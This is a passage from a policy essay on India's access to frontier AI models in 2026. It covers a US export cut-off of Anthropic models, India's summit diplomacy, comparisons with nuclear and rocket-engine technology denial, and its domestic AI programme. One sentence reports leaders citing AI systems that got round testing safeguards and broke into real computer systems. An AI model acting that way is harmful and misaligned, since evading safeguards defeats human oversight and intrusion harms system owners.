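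By then the group had 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the group but acknowledges the criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. Membership therefore gives India no right to chips or models that it could enforce if Washington withheld them. It did give Krishnan a chance to complain in person less than two weeks after the order.

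### Access returns, but not all at once

On 26 June, the day after Krishnan received his assurance, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter allowing it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American and said they run or defend critical infrastructure. An Indian citizen employed by one of them could use the model again, but an Indian power company could not. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

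The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users everywhere the next day, 19 days after the order. But Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over the rest of Project Glasswing, including foreign partners.

India was still negotiating in July. Krishnan told an industry conference on 3 July that his ministry was talking to the Americans about Glasswing access, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that on 13 July he described a "formal process" and named American export restrictions as a hurdle. Since the department had already withdrawn the licence requirement, the US government seems to have kept an informal say over who could use Mythos.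 The June reports that Indian organisations had access are hard to reconcile with these talks, unless the ministry was asking for a newer model or access for more organisations.

Meanwhile CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, set up a "war room" to look for flaws using the models it could get. Two reports differed on what Krishnan's figure of 60 to 70 per cent measured. One gave it as the share of the testing that existing models could handle, the other as how capable they were compared with Mythos. Neither explained how the ministry had worked it out.

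CERT-In got access to Mythos around the start of November. IT ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that the agency would begin slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem" (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026)). The caution makes sense, because the agency may have to send the code of Indian systems to a foreign company's computers to search it for weaknesses with that company's model. The sources did not describe the terms of access, and there is no public sign that those terms protect India from another withdrawal.

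### Review before release

The US government has also begun to intervene earlier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government did not need an export order to get OpenAI to do this. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

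In an executive order of 2 June, the US government had already asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with it before releasing powerful models, and had given federal agencies until August to set up a formal process for assessing the models' cyber abilities. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Krishnan knew of these plans in June, when he told the South China Morning Post that the Americans were considering a review of models "before they are released".

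This should make a sudden recall less likely for Indian users, because officials can raise objections before anyone depends on a model. It also means that the assurance Krishnan described would not cover the most likely kind of refusal, in which Washington delays a model or limits it to American organisations from the start, because India would not be losing access it already had.

### How similar was the rocket engine case?

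The obvious comparison from India's own history is with 1992–93, when the United States pressured Russia into dropping its promise to teach India to build cryogenic engines.

| Point | Rocket engines, 1992–93 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | India's space agency and its Russian supplier | Every foreign national |
| American concern | The know-how could help India build missiles | A jailbreak could help cyberattackers |
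| Indian conduct | India had used part of a space rocket in a missile | Not an issue |
| Warning | More than a year of public pressure before Russia gave way | None |
| What India lost | Technology it had a contract to acquire | Use of an online service |
| What remained | Seven finished rocket stages | Older Claude models and other companies' models |
| Duration | India flew its own engine successfully in 2014 | 19 days for Fable 5; longer for Mythos |

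In both cases a supplier was willing to deliver, and the American government overrode it. Both technologies were also dual-use, and no promise from the buyer could change that. An engineer can use a model to find a flaw and repair it, but a spy can use the same model to find the same flaw. American officials had made a similar argument about engines, saying that an engine was the same engine whatever its purpose.

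The AI order was more abrupt, but it did far less damage and did not single India out. It probably ended quickly in part because it applied so broadly. Anthropic was losing business, American customers had lost the model too, and one of them had gone to court. Russia, by contrast, had been offered $400 million of American space business to give up its promise to India. An order that barred only Indians from a model would cost American companies much less, so India could not count on them to fight it as hard.

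India also had more to work with in 1993 than in 2026. Its engineers reportedly had most of the drawings for the Soviet engine, and the engine they later built followed that design. An Indian company that had used Fable 5 for three days had no model weights to run and had learned almost nothing about how to build one.

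## How does India respond to AI rules drafted by others?

India has signed or helped to write most of the main international declarations on AI, so it has had a larger part in making the rules than its speeches suggest. It had no part in the binding rules, which are European. In talks it asks for wider access to AI, prefers voluntary commitments, and wants each country to choose its own regulations. Two calls in autumn 2026 sought tighter control of the most advanced models, and India was not among the first signatories of either. It is unclear what limits it would accept.

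### Who wrote what

| Text or body | Date | India's part |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | Founding member; lead chair in 2024 |
| G20 leaders' declaration, New Delhi | September 2023 | Chaired the talks |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | October 2023 | No part in drafting |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | Signed the ministers' statement, not the leaders' declaration |
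| UN General Assembly's first AI resolutions | 2024 | Joined the consensus |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | None |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Co-chaired the summit and signed |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | August 2025 | Joined the consensus |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Host |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Not among the first signatories |
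| Paris Call | November 2026 | Did not sign |

Some of these texts committed India to more than its later speeches suggest. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul, India, 26 other countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with President Emmanuel Macron, and India signed the summit's closing statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

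India's complaint about exclusion is strongest where the rules have legal force. An Indian company that sells AI in Europe has to follow the EU's AI Act, although India had no vote on it. But every exporter faces foreign laws, and India's own data protection act of 2023 covers foreign companies that serve people in India. India has shown little interest in binding AI rules of its own. In November 2025 its IT ministry published guidelines in which it saw no need for a separate AI law and listed "Innovation over Restraint" as a principle.

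The US Commerce Department writes the rules that matter most for India's access to chips and models, and it does so under American law. These rules are not in the table, and no summit has negotiated over them.

### What the New Delhi Declaration promises

India hosted an AI summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. More than 100 countries sent representatives, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One participant said Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

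With the AI Impact Summit declaration, other governments were for once responding to an Indian text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU delegations received a revised draft nine days before the leaders met. The final version came out late on 21 February, a day after most people expected it, and both the United States and China were among its endorsers.

The usual figure of 88 endorsers for the New Delhi AI summit declaration is an early count. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The official text in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, for a total of 89. By March the total had reached 91, according to the government magazine New India Samachar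 (2026). Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel.

A text that all of those governments could accept was unlikely to commit them to much. On access, the endorsers recognise "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". They also take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, "a voluntary and non-binding framework to promote access to foundational AI resources". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and a government that endorsed it could still refuse to sell chips to India.

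The declaration never uses the word "compute". The closest it comes to shared computing is a voluntary network of scientific institutions that would "pool AI research capabilities". India shares compute at home through its public GPU programme, which Modi told the other leaders would add 24,000 chips within six months (narendramodi.in, 2026). The declaration sets up no such pool of chips between countries and provides no money to buy one.

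Vaishnaw said the aim of democratising AI resources "has been accepted by all" (The Week, 2026). He was right, but the declaration did not prohibit countries from restricting access to AI models. Less than four months later the United States, which had endorsed it, barred every foreigner from two of the strongest models.

Vaishnaw also announced voluntary commitments by American and Indian AI companies. They agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models, so that governments could study the effect on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing in different languages and local settings, which would help India, with its 22 constitutionally recognised languages. In Seoul two years earlier, 16 developers had instead promised to define what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

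### Modi's comparison with nuclear power

Modi told the summit on 19 February that the real question was what people choose to do with AI today. His "most powerful example" of an earlier choice was nuclear power, which he said had done both great damage and real good. He said AI would also bring disruption if it was "directionless", but "if guided rightly, it becomes a solution" (PMIndia 2026, official English text).

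In this passage, Modi used the example to make the general point that a powerful technology can help or harm. He could have used it to complain about technology denial, but he didn't mention the 1974 test, the refused fuel or the NPT.

The comparison between AI and nuclear power is awkward for India if taken further. Governments have guided nuclear power through a binding treaty, international inspectors and export controls, and India spent decades objecting to how they applied all three. The New Delhi Declaration has no counterpart to any of these, and someone who believed AI was like nuclear power would probably want more than a voluntary library of testing tools.

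Elsewhere in the speech, Modi came closer to the old complaint when he set out a vision for AI called MANAV, from the Hindi word for "human". DQIndia's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi's AI Impact Summit inaugural address* summarises it as "ethical, accountable, sovereign, inclusive, and verifiable AI".

### Which of India's positions echo its objection to the NPT?

India objected to the NPT because it permanently divided states into two classes and placed much heavier obligations on one than the other. Some of India's positions on AI draw on that objection more than others.

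India's most frequent demand is access for developing countries. At the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026, its ambassador, P. Harish, voiced concern that export controls and licensing were widening the technology gap with the Global South, a complaint India could also have made about nuclear reactors in the 1970s. He denounced a tendency to treat developing countries as "mere consumers without any agency or stake" in how others develop and regulate AI, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026).

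But countries that never faced a nuclear embargo now say the same. Malaysia's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September that developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets". Belize's prime minister warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". India's history may add to its anger, but countries without that history also want access to AI.

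According to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the same session that countries should be free to build their own models according to their national priorities. His position resembles India's refusal to accept the NPT's limits on its nuclear choices. It also suits any government, including the American government, that does not want foreigners to regulate its companies.

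India's preference for voluntary commitments on AI is at odds with its objection to the NPT. It had wanted the nuclear powers to accept balanced obligations, but the treaty offered only a vague promise to disarm. The New Delhi Declaration's promises on access are no firmer, even though India was the host this time. India's wish to avoid burdening a young industry explains the preference better than the events of 1968 do. India also needed American support, and the United States was very unlikely to endorse a binding text.

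India accepts binding rules in some areas. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member and provides for inspections, and had destroyed its own stockpile by 2009. In October 2026 it was still calling for "non-discriminatory" implementation of that treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, according to The New Indian Express' *India urges global vigilance over transfer of sensitive weapons technology* (2026). So India might accept a binding AI treaty if the obligations were equal for all members.

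India's record on autonomous weapons makes that less certain. In December 2023 India was one of only four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons. It argued that the subject belonged in existing talks under another convention. Those talks work by consensus, so India can block a result. Harish told the Security Council in November 2026 that responsibility for such weapons "must always rest with humans". India seems more willing to accept this principle than a process that could make it binding.

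Of India's objections to AI rules, its resistance to fixed tiers of states most closely resembles its objection to the NPT. India disliked being placed in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, much as it had disliked the treaty's cutoff date. But it has not opposed every arrangement that sorts countries. It joined the American-led Pax Silica and asked Washington for assured access to AI models as a trusted partner.

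India also wants suppliers to distinguish between other buyers. IANS's *India urges nations to prevent countries like Pakistan from acquiring weaponisable sensitive* (2026) reports that India asked governments that October to keep sensitive technology that can be weaponised from countries like Pakistan that have links to terrorism. Indian diplomats can defend this by pointing to A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales. But suppliers once used the same reasoning against India, giving more weight to who the buyer was than to what it promised. India seems to accept that governments may judge one another by conduct, but it objects to rankings that it had no chance to change or that put it near the bottom.

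### Did New Delhi play down safety?

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety". Its section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and describes a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use. The declaration does not mention catastrophic harm, which India had acknowledged at Bletchley, or the risk thresholds India had agreed to work on in Seoul.

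This shift began before India's summit. The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, France called its own the AI Action Summit in 2025, and India then chose "AI Impact Summit". Many developing countries also had more immediate worries, such as models that worked badly in their languages. India could still point to the AI Safety Institute it set up in January 2025. In July 2026 its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, promised a "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive" future for AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

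India also had a diplomatic reason to keep the text mild. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. If India had insisted on the language of the Bletchley Declaration, the United States might have refused to sign, as it had in France a year earlier, even though the French text said little about safety.

These replies explain the omission, but it was still unwise. India depends on the same American models as everyone else, so it is exposed to their failures whether or not it builds its own. The omission had become harder to defend by September, when leaders of other countries were citing AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

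Some Indians wanted their government to do more. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), published that month, urged the government to shape AI safety through legislation and set an example for other emerging economies.

### Did it tilt to Washington, or settle for a seat at the table?

On the last day of the summit, India signed the Pax Silica declaration with the United States. On 15 November it joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which provides for working groups on supply chains and on protecting critical technologies from "unauthorised access and misuse" (Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026)). Six days earlier, India had been absent when France, Britain, Japan and others signed the Paris Call on AI safety. Critics who see a tilt towards Washington can cite this contrast.

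The pattern is weaker than it looks. Japan and Britain signed both documents, so signing one did not rule out signing the other. China and Russia endorsed the declaration India wrote in February. Nine days after San Francisco, Harish criticised export controls at the Security Council, whose members knew that the United States was using them most on AI.

India seems to be seeking different things from Washington and the UN rather than changing sides. It goes to Washington for chips and models, because American companies have them, and to the UN for support from other developing countries. These aims can still conflict. Under an agreement to keep technology from unauthorised users, somebody has to decide who is authorised, and a country that helps make those decisions will find it harder to object to export licences in general.

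The complaint that India settled for a part in the discussions is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) judged the summit "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". It reported that many had hoped for a way for middle powers to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, and that some left with mixed feelings. India chaired the summit and led the drafting, with most of the world attending, but gained no enforceable rights.

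Its defenders could reply that no enforceable right was on offer. The United States would not have given up control over its exports in return for India hosting, and a declaration without the United States and China would have left out the two countries with the most to share. India can also cite the New Delhi text in later arguments, as Harish did in the Security Council that November. The United States has endorsed its wording on access, which is useful to India but has not yet changed an American decision.

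### What India thinks of the proposals of late 2026

In September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

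India was not on the list of signatories published on 21 September, which remained open to others. South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were on it. Their support makes it hard to argue that a developing country must choose between access and safety, particularly since the signatories also wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries.

The proposal also avoids the flaw India found in the NPT. Its thresholds would apply to models, whoever built them, with no cutoff date for countries to qualify. In practice, only a few American and Chinese companies would cross them at first. India would presumably fear that a strict limit might then stop latecomers from catching up. That would be a reasonable objection to a cap on capability, but it is a weaker argument against testing, which would apply first to the companies that are ahead.

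The Paris Call of 9 November was more detailed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and warn one another of serious incidents. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models. The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), presents these commitments as a foundation for wider use of AI.

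India did not sign and appears not to have publicly explained why. Its absence alone means little, since the United States and China did not sign either. Indian developers rely on openly published models, so India might have had doubts about a passage on the dangers of removing safeguards from them. That would be a weak reason to refuse, because the passage also supports preserving the benefits of open models.

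On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). India would probably welcome the UN as the venue, since Kirti Vardhan Singh had said in Geneva that the dialogue on AI governance must take place there, where India has the same vote as the United States in the General Assembly.

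India may find the deadline harder to accept. Singh had also argued that developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in governance, which nobody could do in a year. The day after Guterres's call, Harish spoke in the Security Council in support of international cooperation "with due regard to national priorities and developmental needs". IANS's account of the speech mentions neither the framework nor the deadline, so India's general support for the UN is not evidence that it accepts either.

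India is seeking a seat on the UN Security Council for 2028–29 and has made AI one of its main priorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UNSC Election 2028-29* (2026). A seat would give India more chances to explain its position.

It is also unclear whether India would support a pause in developing the most advanced systems or a legal limit on what they can do. The closest it has come to a commitment is its agreement in Seoul to work on risk thresholds, which fell well short of a promise to stop anyone from crossing them. Jaishankar's call in September 2026 for an approach that "enables innovation while remaining conscious of its security implications" is broad enough to fit several positions (IANS, *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks*, 2026).

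Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact" dates only from 30 November, and India's view of it is not yet clear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the compact as an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain intends to pursue it through its 2027 G20 presidency. As a G20 member, India should be able to argue over the wording before being asked to sign.

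## Did denial make India more capable, and could it do so in AI?

Denial pushed India to build things it might otherwise have bought, but the results were rarely better or earlier than they would have been without it. India built its own supercomputer within three years because it could still buy the processors, while a rocket engine took about 20 years because nobody would sell India the know-how. AI is more like the supercomputer as long as India can import chips and download open models. If it lost both, it would be in a worse position than it was with the engine.

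### Two claims about the same history

In the popular account, denial made India stronger because its engineers built what foreigners refused to sell. Goswami gives a scholarly version, arguing that countries like India can turn denial into "long-term advantages" and that the 2008 nuclear agreement "basically admitted defeat" for the suppliers. The opposing view is that denial delayed India by decades, which its engineers spent reinventing what other countries already had.

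Both sides can cite the Indian cryogenic engine that flew in 2014, which is evidence of skill and also of a very long delay. Deciding between their claims requires asking how long the substitute took, how good it was, what it cost, how much of it India still imported, and what India would have built anyway. The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened if suppliers had never refused India.

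| Measure | Nuclear power | Supercomputer | Cryogenic engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 years to build a reactor largely alone, against 8 with Canadian help | 3 years | About 20 years |
| Quality | Working reactors, often short of fuel; about a quarter of the capacity planned for 2000 | Close to the refused Cray on suitable problems; poor on the weather program | Works, and lifts two-tonne satellites |
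| Cost | No reliable total | 300–375 million rupees, including a new institution, against 200 million for the weather Cray | About 7.4 billion rupees, against a 2.35 billion contract |
| Imported content | Low in most reactors; much of the uranium since 2008 | All the processors | Seven Russian stages; an engine based on a Soviet design |
| Without denial | Much of the same; India could reprocess fuel by 1964 | Probably some parallel computer; a small one worked in 1986 | Probably an Indian-made copy between 1997 and 2001 |

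The popular claim that denial made India more capable has its strongest support in supercomputing. The American refusal seems to have hastened the founding of C-DAC, which finished its first machine on time and still designs India's supercomputers. But Indian buyers returned to Crays as soon as they could, which suggests that C-DAC's machines did not suit them as well.

The engine supports the opposing claim, because ISRO would very likely have had its own sooner and for less money if Russia had delivered the technology. People who think denial helps could reply that imports can crowd out Indian work, since ISRO set aside its own 12-tonne design when the Soviet offer came. That is a fair point about buying finished engines, but the Soviet contract included training and the right to manufacture.

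The evidence from nuclear power is mixed. India learned to do almost everything from mining to reprocessing, which a country with easy access to foreign fuel might not have bothered to do. Yet its reactors' output recovered quickly after the 2008 waiver ended denial, which would be surprising if denial had been making the industry stronger.

The two claims are partly about different things, because self-reliance is the share of a technology that a country makes itself and capability is what the country can do with it. Denial increased India's self-reliance in all three cases. It reduced India's capability for many years in two of them and had a small effect on capability, whether positive or negative, in the third.

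### The projects nobody celebrates

These three cases are also a biased sample. Indians remember PARAM and the cryogenic engine because both eventually worked, but few remember the semi-cryogenic engine that ISRO abandoned in 1974. *India's Tech Strategy*, a background paper by Jaishankar and Sirkar from the Washington think tank ORF America, reports that India's efforts to manufacture computer chips suffered setbacks in the 1980s and again in the mid-2000s. Those failures had several causes, but anyone who argues that difficulty made India stronger ought to explain why it did not produce a chip industry.

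The same bias affects comparisons between countries. Goswami's own example of successful denial is Iraq in the 1980s, which had few laboratories or partners and faced export controls, intelligence operations and finally war. Iraq was not technologically stronger afterwards, so denial does not build capability as a general rule. At most, it can redirect scientists and money that a country already has.

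### Goswami's framework

Goswami tries to predict when denial will work, using two pairs of questions. The first pair is about how much of the supply chain the suppliers control and how well they cooperate. Strong control with close cooperation makes an "Iron Gate", while strong control with little cooperation makes a "Fragile Bloc". Suppliers that cooperate but control little have only a "Paper Wall", and those that lack both make a "Hollow Threat".

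The second pair covers how good the target's scientists and engineers are and whether it can find other partners. Goswami expects a "Resilient Transformer", which has both skills and partners, to cope best. A "Determined Innovator" has skills but few partners, so it succeeds slowly and at greater cost. A "Dependent Opportunist" has partners but few skills, so it gets the technology without learning to make it. A "Vulnerable Dependent" has neither skills nor partners.

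The framework is useful because it treats denial as a contest in which the target's strengths matter as much as the supplier's rules. It does less well when tested on India's record.

| Case | Suppliers | India's position | Expected resilience | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iron Gate | Skills, few partners | Moderate | A full supply chain, but a small industry |
| Space | Strong control, close cooperation | Skills and partners | Highest | About 20 years to an Indian cryogenic engine |
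| Supercomputers | Fragile Bloc | Few skills, few partners | Lowest | A working machine in 3 years |

India built the supercomputer faster than the cryogenic engine, the opposite of the expected order, partly because a cryogenic engine is harder to build than a parallel computer. The space programme as a whole also fits the prediction better than its most difficult engine does, since India built satellites and smaller rockets while it was developing the engine.

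The framework has more serious problems, though. It treats access to partners as a characteristic of the target, but the United States changed India's access in 1993 by offering Russia space business. It also leaves out whether the target can still buy parts, as C-DAC could when it needed processors.

Goswami's history is weak in places too. The paper dates the supercomputer denial to the sanctions of 1998 and describes a programme launched in 2015 as the response. By 1998 C-DAC had been building supercomputers for a decade, so India did not have the shortage of skills that the paper assumes. The nuclear "Iron Gate" was also only partly closed until 1992, when the suppliers agreed to require full-scope safeguards.

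Goswami concedes that nuclear self-reliance came with "huge costs and delays" that outside help could have reduced. This concession is close to the opposing claim, and it fits the evidence better than the idea that the suppliers were defeated.

### What India learned from foreigners

The popular account also tends to leave out India's successes with foreign help. *India's uneven quest to master technology* (2025), by Dhruva Jaishankar, the head of ORF America, lists many of them. The first five Indian Institutes of Technology, which trained many of the country's best engineers, received equipment and other help from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany and the United Nations. High-yielding wheat from American and international programmes helped India feed itself. The Delhi Metro, begun in the 1990s, drew on money, equipment and training from Japan, South Korea, Germany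 and others.

He counts space, agriculture, public transport, public health and telecommunications as successes, and he thinks India struggled in defence, electronics assembly, chips and nuclear power. Suppliers had refused India technology in both space and nuclear power, yet he counts only space as a success. Nobody imposed a comparable embargo on electronics assembly, and India still fell behind. His essay is a short newspaper column and contains no measurements, but the pattern suggests that denial was not the main reason some industries did better than others.

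He gives more weight to domestic politics and to public and private companies that wanted to protect their monopolies. He also blames cheap licensed production, in which Indian factories made foreign designs without receiving the technology behind them. This partly supports the popular claim, because it shows that easy imports can leave a country dependent. But the remedy is to bargain for training and know-how along with the product, as India did in the 1991 engine contract before denial took the know-how away.

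### What India has built in AI

The IndiaAI Mission began in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees for five years, then about $1.3 billion. It pays private data-centre companies to offer GPUs to Indian users at a low price. The programme has more than 38,000 GPUs, most of them from Nvidia, according to Business Today. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) reports that users pay about 65 rupees an hour. The lowest bids from suppliers averaged nearly 115 rupees over the first three rounds.

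India seems to have more of these chips than it can use. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government was likely to encourage suppliers to rent the chips to foreign customers. It was also buying five years of computing time on the next 10,000 GPUs in advance, so that their owners would not lose money.

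But some people who need chips may still lack them, even though overall demand is low. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite ThePrint's count of 304 approvals up to October 2026. Builders of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, received about 83 per cent of the 12.75 billion rupees in subsidies. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 per cent, and some of them got 18 rupees each. If data centres have GPUs to spare while researchers get almost none, the obstacle is New Delhi's allocation or a shortage of qualified users, not US export controls.

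The government has also chosen 20 proposals for home-built models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The best-known developer is Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up whose models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other developers include Gnani.AI, with a speech model, and BharatGen, with multilingual models. In late August 2026, Sarvam planned to release a trillion-parameter model within six months. Even that would be smaller than the best American and Chinese models, according to *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

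Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, expects the new model to be "very globally competitive" (Phoenix quotes him in Chinese). Lightspeed has invested in Sarvam, so he is not neutral. Size is also only a rough guide to a model's ability, since a well-trained small model can beat a badly trained large one, and an Indian model may do better in Indian languages. Still, Sarvam's largest model in July was about a tenth the size of the one it hoped to build, and that one would not have matched the leaders either.

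### How much of it is Indian?

Sarvam trained its leading models on thousands of imported H100s, using Nvidia's Megatron-LM and NeMo software. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told Business Today that this was "the usual way technological maturity begins". C-DAC's history supports him, although C-DAC wrote much of its own software. But Gogia also warns that a team that builds around Nvidia's tools will find switching "slow, costly and operationally risky".

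India's own supercomputers cannot fill the gap either. The National Supercomputing Mission had installed 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). At the high precision that scientific work requires, about 1,000 H100s would match that on paper. Goswami puts the Indian content of the mission's machines at about half, but the processors come from abroad.

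India is spending much more on chips than on the IndiaAI Mission. On 31 August 2026 it launched Semicon 2.0, a $13.4 billion programme. This succeeds a $10 billion plan from 2021 that attracted the American company Micron and India's Tata Group to Gujarat. The new programme covers up to half of a chip designer's early costs and 30 per cent of an equipment maker's capital spending. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, hopes India will be self-sufficient in chips in about six years.

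This will not soon give India its own AI chips. Jaishankar and Sirkar report that the first Indian plants are to make chips at 28 nanometres and above. The figure refers to a generation of manufacturing, and lower numbers are more advanced. Nvidia's H100 belongs to the 4-nanometre generation, several steps ahead. Chips made at 28 nanometres can be used in cars and household appliances, but they cannot replace a GPU. An Indian company could design an AI chip and have it made in Taiwan, though American export law might then apply to the finished chip.

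Another reason for caution is that India spends only about 0.7 per cent of its national income on research and development, against a world average of 1.8 per cent, according to Jaishankar and Sirkar. T. K. Arun, a columnist for The Core, wants strategic AI protected against the denial of chips but argues that India cannot develop advanced chips at this level of spending. India is also short of AI researchers. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019. The share who stayed had risen to almost 20 per cent by 2022.

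Sahdev thinks the IndiaAI Mission has the wrong priorities because more than 40 per cent of its budget subsidises computing. He argues that chips will get cheaper without India's help, while good data in Indian languages will not appear unless somebody pays to collect it. He is right about data, which is scarce enough that Sarvam has had to train partly on artificial text. But falling prices only help a country that can still buy chips, and a foreign government can cut off the supply of chips in a way it cannot with data. That is a reason to hold some chips as insurance, though a weaker reason to hold chips that nobody uses.

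Denial has contributed little to any of this so far. India launched the mission ten months before the United States announced the AI Diffusion Rule and more than two years before the June 2026 cut-off. Its developers trained their models on American chips they could buy freely. The cut-off may yet bring in more money and talent, but India was building models before it.

### Chinese models as a second supplier

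Goswami expected AI controls to be a "Paper Wall" because algorithms and model weights are easy to copy. The June cut-off showed that this is wrong for closed models, which a company can withdraw within hours, but it holds for openly published ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so India has the alternative partner it lacked when Russia backed out of the engine contract.

In November 2026, Sarvam began selling access to models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI alongside its own. It was already processing more than 450 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day on one DeepSeek model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). That same week, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned about dependence on foreign models, as Business Standard reported in *Foreign AI models can turn India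 into a digital colony* (2026).

Critics objected that a company with public support for building Indian AI was reselling Chinese products. Sarvam replied that private investors had paid for the chips behind the new service and that the income would help fund its own models. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) that the government also denied any misuse of public support. The company's argument is reasonable, because C-DAC sold computers full of foreign chips and it would be strange to hold a start-up to a stricter standard. But the sales suggest that many customers prefer a Chinese model to an Indian one at the price.

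Raghavan also pointed out that the service keeps Indian data in India. Running a Chinese model on Indian servers stops prompts from going to China but does not remove any bias or hidden weakness in the model. Local servers also need protection. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now sell stolen prompts and answers from AI providers for about $1,000 a terabyte, and that India has no mature security standard for those providers.

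American companies have made the same calculation. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes a congressional investigation into their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses 25 families of Chinese models. It told investigators that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost at once.

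Six months is much shorter than the years India needed to replace a rocket engine, so a user who loses one model can recover quickly if another is available. The main weakness is future supply. China could stop publishing its best weights, as any company might once its models become valuable enough. Washington could also press its partners to avoid Chinese models, and the coding company Cursor is already considering phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk". India would keep the versions it had downloaded, but they would gradually become outdated.

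### What would a two-year delay mean?

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If India's best available model were two years behind the frontier, the gap would be

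24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

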